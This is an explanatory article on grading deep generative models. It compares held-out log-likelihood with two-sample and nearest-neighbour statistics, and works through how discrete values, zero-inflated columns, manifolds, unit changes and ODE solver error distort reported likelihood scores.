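# Log-likelihood as a metric for deep generative models, and the two-sample and nearest-neighbour statistics used instead

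## Two ways to grade a generative model

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from a set of examples and then produces new examples from it. The examples may be photographs, sentences, molecules or patient records, all represented as lists of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for instance, is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers assume that the real examples come from an unknown distribution $p$. The trained model defines a second distribution, $q$. Training aims to bring $q$ close to $p$, and grading a model means measuring how close they are.

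Grading a generative model is harder than grading a classifier. Each test image has a correct label, so a classifier can be graded by its share of errors. A request for a new photograph of a horse has no single correct answer, so the grade has to reflect the ranges of horses the model would produce and how often it would produce each kind. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, divide this into fidelity, which is whether the generated examples look like real data, and diversity, which is whether they cover all of it. A model that produces the same realistic horse every time has fidelity but almost no diversity. A person can spot gross failures in generated images by looking at them. Tables of numbers can't be checked this way, as Wright and colleagues note, so they have to be graded by calculation.

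Generative models are commonly graded in two ways. The first computes how much probability the model gives to held-out data, which are real data not used in training. The second measures how much a batch of generated examples differs from a batch of real ones. Some models don't yield probabilities, so the first method can't be used on them.

### Which models have a likelihood

The likelihood of a data point is the probability the model assigns to it. For continuous data, such as heights or voltages, it is a density, or probability per unit of volume. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, sorts the main families of models by whether the likelihood is exact, approximate or missing.

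Autoregressive models build an example piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. Large language models work this way, with fragments of words as the pieces. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact likelihood of the whole example.

A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns data into simple noise, usually Gaussian. Run backwards, it turns noise into data. To find the density at a point $x$, one maps $x$ to its noise value, looks up the noise density there, and multiplies by a factor for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around $x$:

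$$q(x) = p_{\text{noise}}(f(x)) \left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

This is exact too. If $f$ is the solution of a differential equation, the model is a continuous flow, and the stretching factor becomes an integral that a computer has to approximate.

A latent-variable model draws hidden variables and then generates the data from them. The best-known kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Many hidden values could have led to the same $x$, so the likelihood is an integral over all of them. With a neural network inside it, that integral has no practical exact solution. VAEs therefore maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which can be estimated.

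A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to real examples until only noise remains, so it can later generate an image from pure noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists the likelihood of these models as approximate, because training uses a lower bound much like the VAE's. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) describe the likelihood as exact, because a diffusion model can also be treated as a continuous flow, but they add that evaluating it exactly is not possible in practice. The bound and the flow's integral are different quantities, so a published likelihood for a diffusion model means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

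A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an implicit model, which means it produces samples but no density, so it has no likelihood to report. One network turns noise into examples while a second learns to tell those examples from real ones, and the first learns to make the second fail. Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019), in *Normalizing Flows*, list the lack of an exact density as one of the practical limitations of both GANs and VAEs.

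GANs matter less than they used to. According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, who write for physicists, the best samples now come from diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models, which are continuous flows. Normalizing flows are still the usual choice when the goal is the density itself, and VAEs are still used, partly to compress data for another model. Most current models therefore have some sort of likelihood, but approximating it often takes a lot of computation.

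### Average log-likelihood

Given held-out points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the traditional grade is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i)$$

The score uses a logarithm because the likelihoods of independent points multiply, and the product of thousands of small numbers is too small for a computer to represent. A higher score means the model gave more probability to data outside its training set.

With enough test points this average settles near its expected value under $p$, and the expected value splits into two parts. Write $\log q(x)$ as $\log p(x)$ minus $\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ and average both terms over true data. The first average is minus the entropy of the data, $H(p)$, which measures how unpredictable the data are in themselves. The second is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-ratio of the true density to the model's. This gives the identity that *Entropic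 Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) takes as its starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - H(p)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The highest possible score is therefore $-H(p)$, and only the true distribution reaches it. On a small test set, however, a model can score higher than the true distribution by luck.

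For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads 75% of the time, and take logarithms to base 2. The entropy is 0.811 bits, so a perfect model scores −0.811. A model that treats the coin as fair scores −1, and a model that assigns heads a probability of 90% scores −0.944. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.189 and 0.133 bits, so the second model is better by 0.056 bits.

If nobody knows how the coin is bent, the two scores still differ by 0.056, because the entropy is the same for both models and cancels in the subtraction. But we can't tell from −0.944 alone whether the model is nearly perfect or badly off. Anyone who grades models of photographs or text has the same problem. The usual workaround is to treat the best model as a stand-in for the true distribution. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this for text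 and estimates the entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte. By the identity above, that figure is an upper bound on the true entropy, up to sampling error. The true entropy could be much lower, and the best model would then be correspondingly further from the true distribution.

The identity also holds only for the expected value, which a test set can only estimate. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved that no finite number of test points is enough to rank models by KL divergence in every case. This is because a model may give almost no probability to an event that happens one time in a million. The event's log-probability is then so negative that it can dominate the true average, but a test set of ten thousand points will probably not contain the event.

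### Nats and bits per dimension

With natural logarithms the unit of the score is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Scores for whole images run to thousands of nats and grow with the size of the image, so papers usually divide by the number of values, $N$, and flip the sign:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log q(x)}{N \ln 2}$$

where the logarithm on top is in nats. Lower is now better.

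*Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, reports a score of 3.08 bits per dimension for Flow++, a normalizing flow from 2019, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. Each pixel has three colour values, so $N$ = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The average image therefore has a negative log-likelihood of 3.08 × 3,072 ≈ 9,462 bits, which is about 6,558 nats after multiplying by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

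Dividing by $N$ makes differences look small. An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension, from 3.08 to 3.07, is about 31 bits per image, so the better model gives a test image nearly two billion times as much probability on (geometric) average.

Flow++ also scored 3.86 on ImageNet pictures of the same size. The two collections have different entropies, which no longer cancel, and the ImageNet pictures may be harder to predict, so the score doesn't show that Flow++ fits them worse. Tables work the same way, with the number of columns as $N$.

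### The two-sample problem

The other kind of grade comes from an old problem in statistics, which is to decide whether two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the same, given a set of points from each. For a generative model, one set holds real examples and the other holds generated ones. A two-sample statistic is a number computed from the two sets that grows as $P$ and $Q$ become more different.

This approach does not require a density. If both densities were known, the likelihood ratio would be the ideal statistic, and *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) includes a likelihood-ratio test where both formulas are available. That test can't be used when there are only samples, but sample-based statistics can, on a GAN as well as on a flow.

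Even two sets of samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so the test needs a threshold. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe a general way to set one, which is to shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" at random many times and recompute the statistic after each shuffle. This shows how large the statistic gets when the labels mean nothing. If the actual value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. In the standard terms, which *B-tests* (2013) gives, the accepted rate of false alarms (here 5%) is the test's level, and the chance of detecting a real difference is its power.

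A test's pass-or-fail verdict is of limited use for grading models. No trained model matches its data exactly, and Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that with enough generated samples, any test will eventually detect the discrepancy. Two models can both fail even when one is far better, so it makes more sense to look at how large the difference is and where in the data it lies.

Many of these statistics use nearest neighbours. They combine the real and generated points into one pooled sample, keeping track of which set each point came from. The nearest neighbour of a point is the other point in the pooled sample that is closest to it under some chosen distance, and its $k$ nearest neighbours are the $k$ closest. For example, if the real points are at 1, 3 and 10 on a line and the generated points are at 4 and 11, the nearest neighbour of the real point at 3 is the generated point at 4,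 and the nearest neighbour of the real point at 1 is the real point at 3. If the two distributions are equal, a point's neighbours should come from its own set no more often than chance predicts. The nearest-neighbour test checks this by counting how often neighbours come from the same set.

The choice of distance matters a lot. In a table with age in years and income in euros, a difference of 100 euros counts for more than an age difference of 80 years unless someone rescales the columns first.

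### Why log-likelihood became the default

*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) called log-likelihood the de facto standard for training and evaluating models in density estimation and related tasks. It became the standard for good reasons, most of which still hold.

The simplest reason to grade a model by log-likelihood is that many models are trained on it. Maximising average log-likelihood over the training data is the practical version of minimising the KL divergence. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, classes autoregressive models, VAEs and diffusion models as likelihood-based. Autoregressive models maximise the likelihood directly, while VAEs and diffusion models maximise a lower bound on it. For all three, the held-out score measures on new data what training improved on the training data, as test error does for a classifier.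 A gap between the training and held-out scores is a sign of overfitting.

For discrete data, the score also has a meaning outside machine learning. Theis and colleagues recall Claude Shannon's result that the negative log-likelihood in bits is the average length to which a coding scheme built on the model can losslessly compress the data. People can compare these lengths without agreeing on what makes a picture look good. The stored pixels of a CIFAR-10 image take up 3,072 bytes, and the Flow++ score corresponds to about 1,183 bytes. Flow++ works with densities, so this comparison makes sense only because the model adds noise to the whole-number pixel values.

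Log-likelihood also doesn't require choosing a distance. If a table records height in metres instead of centimetres, every density over that column goes up by a factor of 100, so every model's score rises by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and the differences between models don't change. Any other invertible change of variables also leaves these differences unchanged. But the same change of units can give a point a different nearest neighbour.

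Log-likelihood also heavily penalises omissions. If a model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the test set, its score drops to minus infinity. GANs commonly suffer from mode collapse, where they produce only some kinds of image, and a GAN with this fault would score very badly if it had a likelihood. Log-likelihood takes little compute for autoregressive models and ordinary flows, since it needs no generated samples. Despite their negative results, Aiyer and colleagues describe evaluation on held-out data as the simplest, least resource-intensive and most scalable way to compare models.

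Current papers often report both kinds of grade. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) reports bits per dimension on the full CIFAR-10 test set and a two-sample statistic, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), computed from 50,000 generated images. FID compares images using the feature vectors that a pretrained network computes from them. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend tests on samples even for models with a tractable likelihood, arguing that the two approaches detect different failures.

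## Why a density score can grow without limit

A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0, but a density can be arbitrarily large. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (Papamakarios, 2019) explains the density at a point as the probability that a data point lands in a small ball around that point, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.001 has a density of 1,000 inside the interval, and a log-density of about 6.9 nats.

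For an ordinary continuous distribution, the ratio of probability to volume approaches a finite number as the region shrinks, because the two shrink together. But if 30% of the values in a column are exactly zero, every interval around zero holds at least 30% of the probability. The ratio then grows without limit as the interval shrinks, and the true distribution has no density there. A density model can still be fitted to such data, but its score has no maximum. The same happens with whole numbers, and with points that lie on a curve or surface inside a larger space.

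### Whole-number pixels and added noise

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A density model treats that number as a point on a continuous line, so it can put a narrow spike on each of the 256 values and leave the gaps nearly empty. Held-out images use the same 256 values, so the spikes raise their score too. Theis and colleagues point out that whole-number data, treated as continuous, have an entropy of minus infinity. The best possible score, $-H(p)$, is therefore plus infinity.

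A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so making every spike ten times narrower adds 3,072 × ln 10 ≈ 7,074 nats to the log-likelihood. This is an improvement of 3.32 bits per dimension, which is larger than Flow++'s entire score of 3.08. After rounding to whole numbers, the generated images would not change.

The standard repair is dequantization, which means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before training and testing. A stored 17 becomes some number between 17 and 18. Theis and colleagues show why this works. Let $P(x)$ be the true probability of a whole-number image $x$ with $D$ values, let $u$ be noise drawn uniformly from the unit cube $[0,1)^D$, and let $q$ be the model's density. Integrating $q$ over the cube that starts at $x$ gives a proper probability for the stored image:

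$$Q(x) = \int_{[0,1)^D} q(x+u)\, du$$

The expected score on the noisy data is

$$\sum_x P(x) \int_{[0,1)^D} \log q(x+u)\, du$$

The cube has volume 1, so the inner integral is simply the average of $\log q$ over the cube. Jensen's inequality says that for a function that curves downwards, as the logarithm does, the average of the function is never greater than the function of the average. For each image, therefore,

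$$\int_{[0,1)^D} \log q(x+u)\, du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1)^D} q(x+u)\, du = \log Q(x)$$

Multiplying by $P(x)$ and summing over all images gives

$$\sum_x P(x) \int_{[0,1)^D} \log q(x+u)\, du \;\le\; \sum_x P(x) \log Q(x)$$

The left side is the score that a benchmark reports. The right side is the log-likelihood of a discrete model, which can't exceed 0. So the continuous score can't exceed 0 either, and it is a lower bound on the discrete score. This lower bound justifies converting the Flow++ score into a file size.

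Uneven density inside a cube now lowers the score. Suppose a model puts all its probability for one pixel between 17 and 18. If the density is 1 throughout, the average log-density is 0. If it is 1.9 on the left half and 0.1 on the right half, the total probability is still 1, but the average log-density is (ln 1.9 + ln 0.1)/2 ≈ −0.83 nats.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the density is flat across each cube, and smooth neural networks are bad at producing flat blocks with sharp edges. *Flow++* (2019) therefore replaced the uniform noise with noise from a second flow, which learns a suitable noise distribution for each image. The score must then include a correction for the density of that noise. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) tightened the bound further by averaging over several noise draws inside the logarithm. A tighter bound improves the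 reported number even if the discrete model $Q$ is no better, so two published scores may differ partly because of the noise. It's not clear how much this matters with newer networks. *Jet* (2024) compared a 64-layer flow plus a 16-layer noise model to a plain 80-layer flow, and found no significant improvement from the learned noise.

The noise that gives the best score doesn't always give the best model. According to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), diffusion models are trained with Gaussian noise around each pixel value but evaluated with uniform noise, and this mismatch lowers their likelihood. For flows, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave the best samples, on pixel values running from −1 to 1. Dequantization noise has a standard deviation of only 0.002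 on that scale. The larger deviation is about six grey levels, so the noise extends into neighbouring pixel values and the Jensen argument no longer applies. The score then measures the fit to a blurred version of the data. Less noise would reduce the blur, but *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) reports that training then tends to become unstable because the log-likelihood is unbounded.

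### Columns with many zeros

In tabular data, a spike often sits on a single value. *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features* (2026) gives as examples zero working hours, which may mean unemployment, and a drug dose of zero, which may mean no treatment. Statisticians call such columns zero-inflated.

Take a column of amounts in euros in which 30% of the entries are exactly zero. A model puts 30% of its probability in a flat bump of width $w$ around zero and fits the other entries with some smooth curve. The density at zero is about $0.3/w$, so the zeros contribute

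$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{w}$$

to the average score. With a bump one euro wide, that is −0.36 nats. At ten cents it is 0.33, and at one cent it is 1.02. Each tenfold narrowing adds 0.3 × ln 10 ≈ 0.69 nats. The share of zeros was already right and the curve for the other entries hasn't changed, so nothing else has improved.

The bonus can also outweigh a real error. Suppose a second model gives zeros 10% of the probability instead of the correct 30%, and is otherwise the same. This error lowers its average log-likelihood by 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.15 nats. If its bump is also ten times narrower, it still scores more than half a nat higher than the first model.

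This happens with real fitting methods. Hamamoto (2023), in *Copula-Based Density Estimation Models for Multivariate Zero-Inflated Continuous Data*, notes that mixtures of Gaussians often collapse onto the axes as infinitely narrow components, and that the result has an "unfairly large likelihood" but fits the data poorly. The problem gets harder with more zero-inflated columns, because each record can have zeros in any combination of them. Twenty columns allow over a million combinations, each with its own point, line, surface or volume to model.

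One fix, used by Hamamoto, is to score a zero by its probability and any other value by its density, so that narrowing a bump at zero no longer raises the score. *C2FAR* (2023), a forecasting method, divides the number line into progressively finer bins, and the smallest bin limits how narrow a spike can get. *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (2025) describes TabCascade, a generator that first produces a coarse state for each entry and then uses a flow to fill in the numerical detail. These fixes only help a comparison if every model uses the same one, because a plain density model could make its spike narrow enough to beat any model that scores zeros by their probability.

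### How the tabular benchmarks avoid spikes

Researchers comparing flows on tabular data have mostly used four datasets that Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017) prepared from a public repository for *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*. They followed the preparation used for an earlier density model, *RNADE* (2013), removing discrete columns and rescaling the others to mean zero and standard deviation one. Their stated purpose was to avoid "trivial high densities" that would make the comparison hard to interpret.

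POWER records a household's electricity use over 47 months. Papamakarios and colleagues dropped the date, and they dropped global reactive power because many of its values seemed to be exactly zero. They added uniform noise to each remaining column, enough to make repeated values unlikely but too little to change the data much. They removed five columns from HEPMASS, a table of simulated or recorded particle collisions, because the values in those columns repeated too often. They removed seven columns from MINIBOONE, which comes from a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, for the same reason, along with 11 outlying records that had −1000 in every column.

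In GAS, which holds readings from 16 chemical sensors, the problem was instead that some columns nearly duplicated others. The preparation removed columns whose correlation with another exceeded 0.98, leaving eight. Near-duplicates matter because they squeeze the points towards a line. For two Gaussian columns with correlation $\rho$, modelling the correlation raises the best possible score by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats. The gain is 1.6 nats at a correlation of 0.98 and 4.3 at 0.9999, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

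The table below gives test scores in nats, where higher is better. The 2017 column shows the best model that Papamakarios and colleagues tested. The 2022 column shows the best of three newer flows from *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato, 2022). Both columns use the same data preparation and test sets.

| Dataset | Columns kept | Single Gaussian | Best in 2017 | Best in 2022 |
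|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 6 | −7.74 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| GAS | 8 | −3.58 | 10.08 | 13.29 |
| HEPMASS | 21 | −27.93 | −15.15 | −13.83 |
| MINIBOONE | 43 | −37.24 | −11.68 | −9.45 |

Removing the worst columns was reasonable. Scores on POWER improved by 0.29 nats between 2017 and 2022, and in a column with 30% zeros, a model could gain more than twice that by making its spike at zero ten times narrower. If such a column had been left in, the ranking might have depended mostly on which models had the narrowest spikes.

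But the scores apply only to the cleaned tables, so a high score is no evidence that a model can handle zero-inflated columns, which are common in medical and financial data. The same limit applies to later work that followed the 2017 procedure, such as *Kernelised Normalising Flows* (English, Kirchler and Lippert, 2023). The scores also depend on the width of the noise. If a column's values sit on a grid and the noise is narrower than the grid spacing, halving the noise width raises the best possible score by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

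Some spikes may also remain, because Papamakarios and colleagues report adding noise to POWER but not to the other three tables, and instruments record readings to a limited number of digits. GAS shows the largest gain since 2017, at 3.21 nats. Newer flows may fit its shape better, or they may be fitting sharper ridges in the data, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Learning the surface but not the distribution on it

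Removing repeated values doesn't help if the data lie on a manifold, meaning a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Natural images are thought to lie on or near one, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. A manifold has no volume in the larger space, so a model can raise its density along the whole of it without limit. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) that the model can do this while learning the wrong distribution on the manifold, which they call manifold overfitting.

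Their simplest example has only two possible values: −1 with probability 0.3, and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a pair of Gaussian bumps at those values, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and a shared width $\sigma$. Once the bumps are narrow enough not to overlap, the expected score is

$$0.3 \ln \lambda + 0.7 \ln(1-\lambda) - \ln \sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

At any fixed width, the correct weight of 0.3 scores best, 0.58 nats above a weight of 0.8. But the term $-\ln \sigma$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so the model with the wrong weight scores higher than the correct one once its bumps are less than about 56% as wide. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on this data and rounded its output to −1 or 1, the output was 1 with probability 0.53 instead of 0.7.

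Their theorem generalizes the example. For any smooth distribution on the manifold, whether or not it matches the data, there is a sequence of models whose densities go to infinity everywhere on the manifold and to zero away from it, and whose samples approach that distribution. The proof builds the sequence by adding Gaussian noise to the distribution and shrinking the noise. The original theorem required the manifold to be analytic, a strict form of smoothness, but *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any smooth manifold.

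Held-out data can't reveal the problem. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes training points, so new points score badly. Here the held-out points lie on the same manifold as the training points and score just as well, even with unlimited data. The score also no longer tracks the KL divergence from the true distribution, which is infinite for every full-dimensional density, whatever its score.

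The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tested this by training an energy-based model, a network that outputs an unnormalized log-density, on points from a circle, most of them on the right side. The model learned the circle but gave the highest density to the top. When they first compressed the data to fewer dimensions with an autoencoder and then fitted the density, the peak was in roughly the correct place.

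The paper also tests the two-step method on images, using FID, where lower is better. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a VAE scored 311.5, and fitting a flow to its compressed representations lowered this to 52.9. Adding Gaussian noise to the images did not help a larger VAE, which scored 300.1 without noise and 302.2 with it. For an autoregressive model on CIFAR-10, noise improved FID from 162.6 to 136.1, while the two-step version did worse than both at 186.9, though the paper flags some of its FID scores as unreliable.

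Dequantizing images gives the data volume in every direction and puts a ceiling on the score, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to dequantized pixels. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that the same failure can still occur when the density is sharply peaked around a manifold. The 2024 survey recommends using sample-based metrics instead of test log-likelihood for manifold data. It also proves that even when a sequence of models does learn the correct distribution, its densities must grow without limit near the manifold and go to zero away from it, so changing the training method can't remove this instability.

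### What a change of units does

Dividing a column by its standard deviation $s$, as the tabular benchmarks do, shifts every model's average score by the same amount, $\ln s$, just as switching from centimetres to metres does. Neither a positive score nor a score of zero therefore has any special meaning.

Changing the scale of the data can change a model's score by thousands of nats. Papamakarios and colleagues stretched CIFAR-10 pixel values onto an unbounded scale before training, and a ten-layer flow scored 3,049 nats on that scale. Converted back to a scale from 0 to 256, the score for the same model and images was 4.31 bits per dimension, which is about −9,180 nats.

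The same conversion preserved the gap between two models. A five-layer version scored 2,936 nats on the stretched scale, 113 fewer than the ten-layer one. Dividing 113 by 3,072 × ln 2 gives 0.05 bits per dimension, which matches the gap between their converted scores of 4.36 and 4.31. Similarly, in compression, Papamakarios points out that storing a continuous value more precisely takes more bits, but the number of extra bits doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels in a comparison.

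The gap between two models is guaranteed to stay the same only under invertible changes applied to the same data. Adding noise or dropping a column can change the gap and even reverse the models' order. In Hamamoto's mixed scores, rescaling affects only the non-zero values, so in the column with 30% zeros, switching from euros to cents lowers the average score by 0.7 × ln 100 ≈ 3.22 nats instead of the full 4.61. The gap between two models still doesn't change, but a zero record and a non-zero record can swap places when individual records are ranked by score.

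A score difference that doesn't depend on units can still be meaningless. If one model's bump at zero is ten times narrower than another's in euros, it is also ten times narrower in cents, so its 0.69-nat advantage stays the same.

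## Numerical error in the likelihoods that flows and diffusion models compute

A model can have a well-defined density and still get the wrong log-likelihood, because the computer only approximates the formula for that density. Rerunning the evaluation with the same solver and settings gives the same wrong number, and a larger test set doesn't average the error away.

### From a determinant to an integral

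On a log scale, the density formula for a normalizing flow $f$ is

$$\log q(x) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

In this change-of-variables formula, $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Computing its determinant in $d$ dimensions generally takes on the order of $d^3$ operations (Onken, Wu Fung and colleagues, 2020, *OT-Flow*), so designers of flows use layers whose Jacobians have a structure that simplifies this calculation, such as a triangular one.

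A continuous flow has a velocity field $v(z,t)$ instead of a stack of layers. A data point starts at $z(0)=x$ and moves with that velocity until time $T$, when it should look like noise. Its log-density is

$$\log q(x) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(z(T)) + \int_0^T \mathrm{tr}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}(z(t),t)\,dt$$

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To see where it comes from, take a short time step $h$ and write $J$ for $\partial v/\partial z$. The point moves to about $z + hv$, and the Jacobian of that move is $I + hJ$. Its log-determinant is

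$$\log\det(I+hJ) = h\,\mathrm{tr}\,J - \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,J^2 + \dots$$

As the steps get shorter, the first terms add up to the integral and the others vanish. Computing the trace exactly takes about $d^2$ operations. Estimating it randomly takes about $d$ but adds noise, which is a separate problem.

Diffusion models get their likelihoods from the same integral. The noising procedure has a deterministic counterpart, which *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2025) gives in a form equivalent to

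$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

Here $a$ is the steady drift in the noising procedure, $g$ is the strength of the noise, and $p_t$ is the density of the data after noising up to time $t$. The network estimates the gradient. If the estimate were perfect, the deterministic path and the random one would produce the same distribution. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two distributions may differ when the estimate is imperfect. The likelihood is then that of the deterministic sampler, even if the published images came from the random one.

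### Ten Euler steps

The simplest way to follow a velocity field is Euler's method, which repeatedly computes the velocity and moves one step in a straight line. Suppose a one-dimensional flow from data to noise has velocity $10z$ for one unit of time, and the noise is a standard Gaussian. The exact flow multiplies every point by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. The trace is 10 everywhere, so its integral is 10, the logarithm of that factor.

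With ten Euler steps of length 0.1, each step moves $z$ to $z + 0.1 \times 10z = 2z$, so together they multiply $z$ by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, whose logarithm is 6.93. The integrated trace is still 10. The computed log-density is therefore $\log p_{\text{noise}}(1024x) + 10$, when the correct value for the map used is $\log p_{\text{noise}}(1024x) + 6.93$. The computed value is 3.07 nats too high at every point, and the "density" integrates to about 21.5 instead of 1. If the data were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/1,024, this calculation would give a score 3.07 nats above the best possible one.

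Taking more steps reduces the error, and so does using a more accurate method. Heun's method averages two velocities per step, and the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method combines four. Computing each velocity takes one run of the neural network.

| Method | Steps | Velocity evaluations | Log of actual stretch | Excess in nats | Total "probability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 10 | 10 | 6.93 | 3.07 | 21.5 |
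| Euler | 100 | 100 | 9.53 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Euler | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Heun | 10 | 20 | 9.16 | 0.84 | 2.31 |
| Runge–Kutta 4 | 10 | 40 | 9.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Even small errors can matter for images. Overestimating the log-likelihood by 0.05 nats in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would improve the score by 0.07 bits per dimension, which is more than many real improvements.

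An adaptive solver, such as the Dormand–Prince method, makes two estimates of each step and shortens the step if they differ by more than a set tolerance. It therefore takes shorter steps where the velocity changes quickly. *From Euler to Dormand-Prince* (2026), which compared solvers for flow matching, found that the adaptive solver concentrated its steps near $t=1$, where noise has almost become data.

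The error can make the reported density too low as well as too high. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) shows that the leading error for a single Euler step, in any number of dimensions, is half the trace of the squared Jacobian. In one dimension this is never negative, so short Euler steps from data to noise always overestimate the density. In two dimensions, the Jacobian of a flow that rotates points has a trace of zero, but each Euler step moves the points in a straight line, which pushes them outwards. The reported density leaves out this expansion and is too low.

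Another repair is to take the determinant of the steps the computer actually makes. In the example, this adds $\ln 2$ per step, which gives 6.93 and a density that integrates to 1. *PrT-Flow* (2026) does this for a flow that chooses actions in reinforcement learning. It needs a specially designed network, because each step must be invertible and the determinant of an ordinary network is slow to compute. *A few-parameter flow for lattice $\phi^4$ theory fitted by linear least squares* (2026) splits a physics model's flow into substeps with known Jacobians, so it never evaluates the integral. This repair leaves less freedom in designing the model, and changing the number of steps changes the distribution being scored.

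### Solver settings in recent work

*Compatible Likelihoods for Flow Matching on Manifolds* (Ng, Batzolis and Girolami, 2026) scores two models of a checkerboard pattern on a sphere, computing every trace exactly so that only the solver could introduce numerical error. One model uses standard Riemannian flow matching (RFM), a version of flow matching for curved spaces. The other, RG-VFM, predicts where a point will end up and converts that prediction into a velocity. Scores are in bits, and lower is better. A uniform distribution over the sphere would score 3.65.

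| Solver tolerance | RFM score | RG-VFM score | RFM evaluations | RG-VFM evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.48 | 16.6 | 32 | 452 |
| 0.001 | 2.47 | 130.0 | 50 | 2,318 |
| 0.0001 | 2.47 | 312.3 | 134 | 10,328 |
| 0.00001 | 2.47 | 533.5 | 494 | 34,694 |

At tighter tolerances, RG-VFM ran past the five-minute limit, while RFM stayed at 2.47. With Euler's method, RG-VFM scored 1.7 bits at 50 steps and 723.7 at 10,000. Judged at 50 steps alone, it would have appeared to beat RFM, which settled at about 2.5. All 12 RG-VFM runs with solvers designed for abruptly changing velocities also hit a 15-minute limit, leaving no settled RG-VFM score for the sphere. In a simpler test on a circle, Ng and colleagues traced the difficulty to a velocity that nearly jumps.

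Solver choices vary widely in published work. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) uses Euler's method for the likelihood equation in all its experiments. *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces* (2025) uses an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver with a tolerance of 0.001. To decide how much computation to use for its trace estimates, it compared them with a reference that averaged 32 random runs. Such averaging reduces the noise in the trace but can't remove the solver's error. Onken and colleagues used more steps for testing than for training, partly to check that their flow still approximated a continuous one. This is sensible because a network trained with a few fixed steps can fit the errors of those steps.

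Numerical error can hide small differences between scores. Jiang and colleagues used 128 Heun steps to score LangFlow, a language model that turns continuous noise into text. Narrowing the noise used in its likelihood bound by 0.02% worsened the score by 0.00013 nats per token (a word or word fragment). On a small subset of the texts, doubling the steps to 256 shifted the measured effect by 0.0007, with a standard error of 0.0005, so the effect was too small to resolve. Narrowing the noise by 1% worsened the score by about 0.075 nats per token, and that result held when the solver settings changed.

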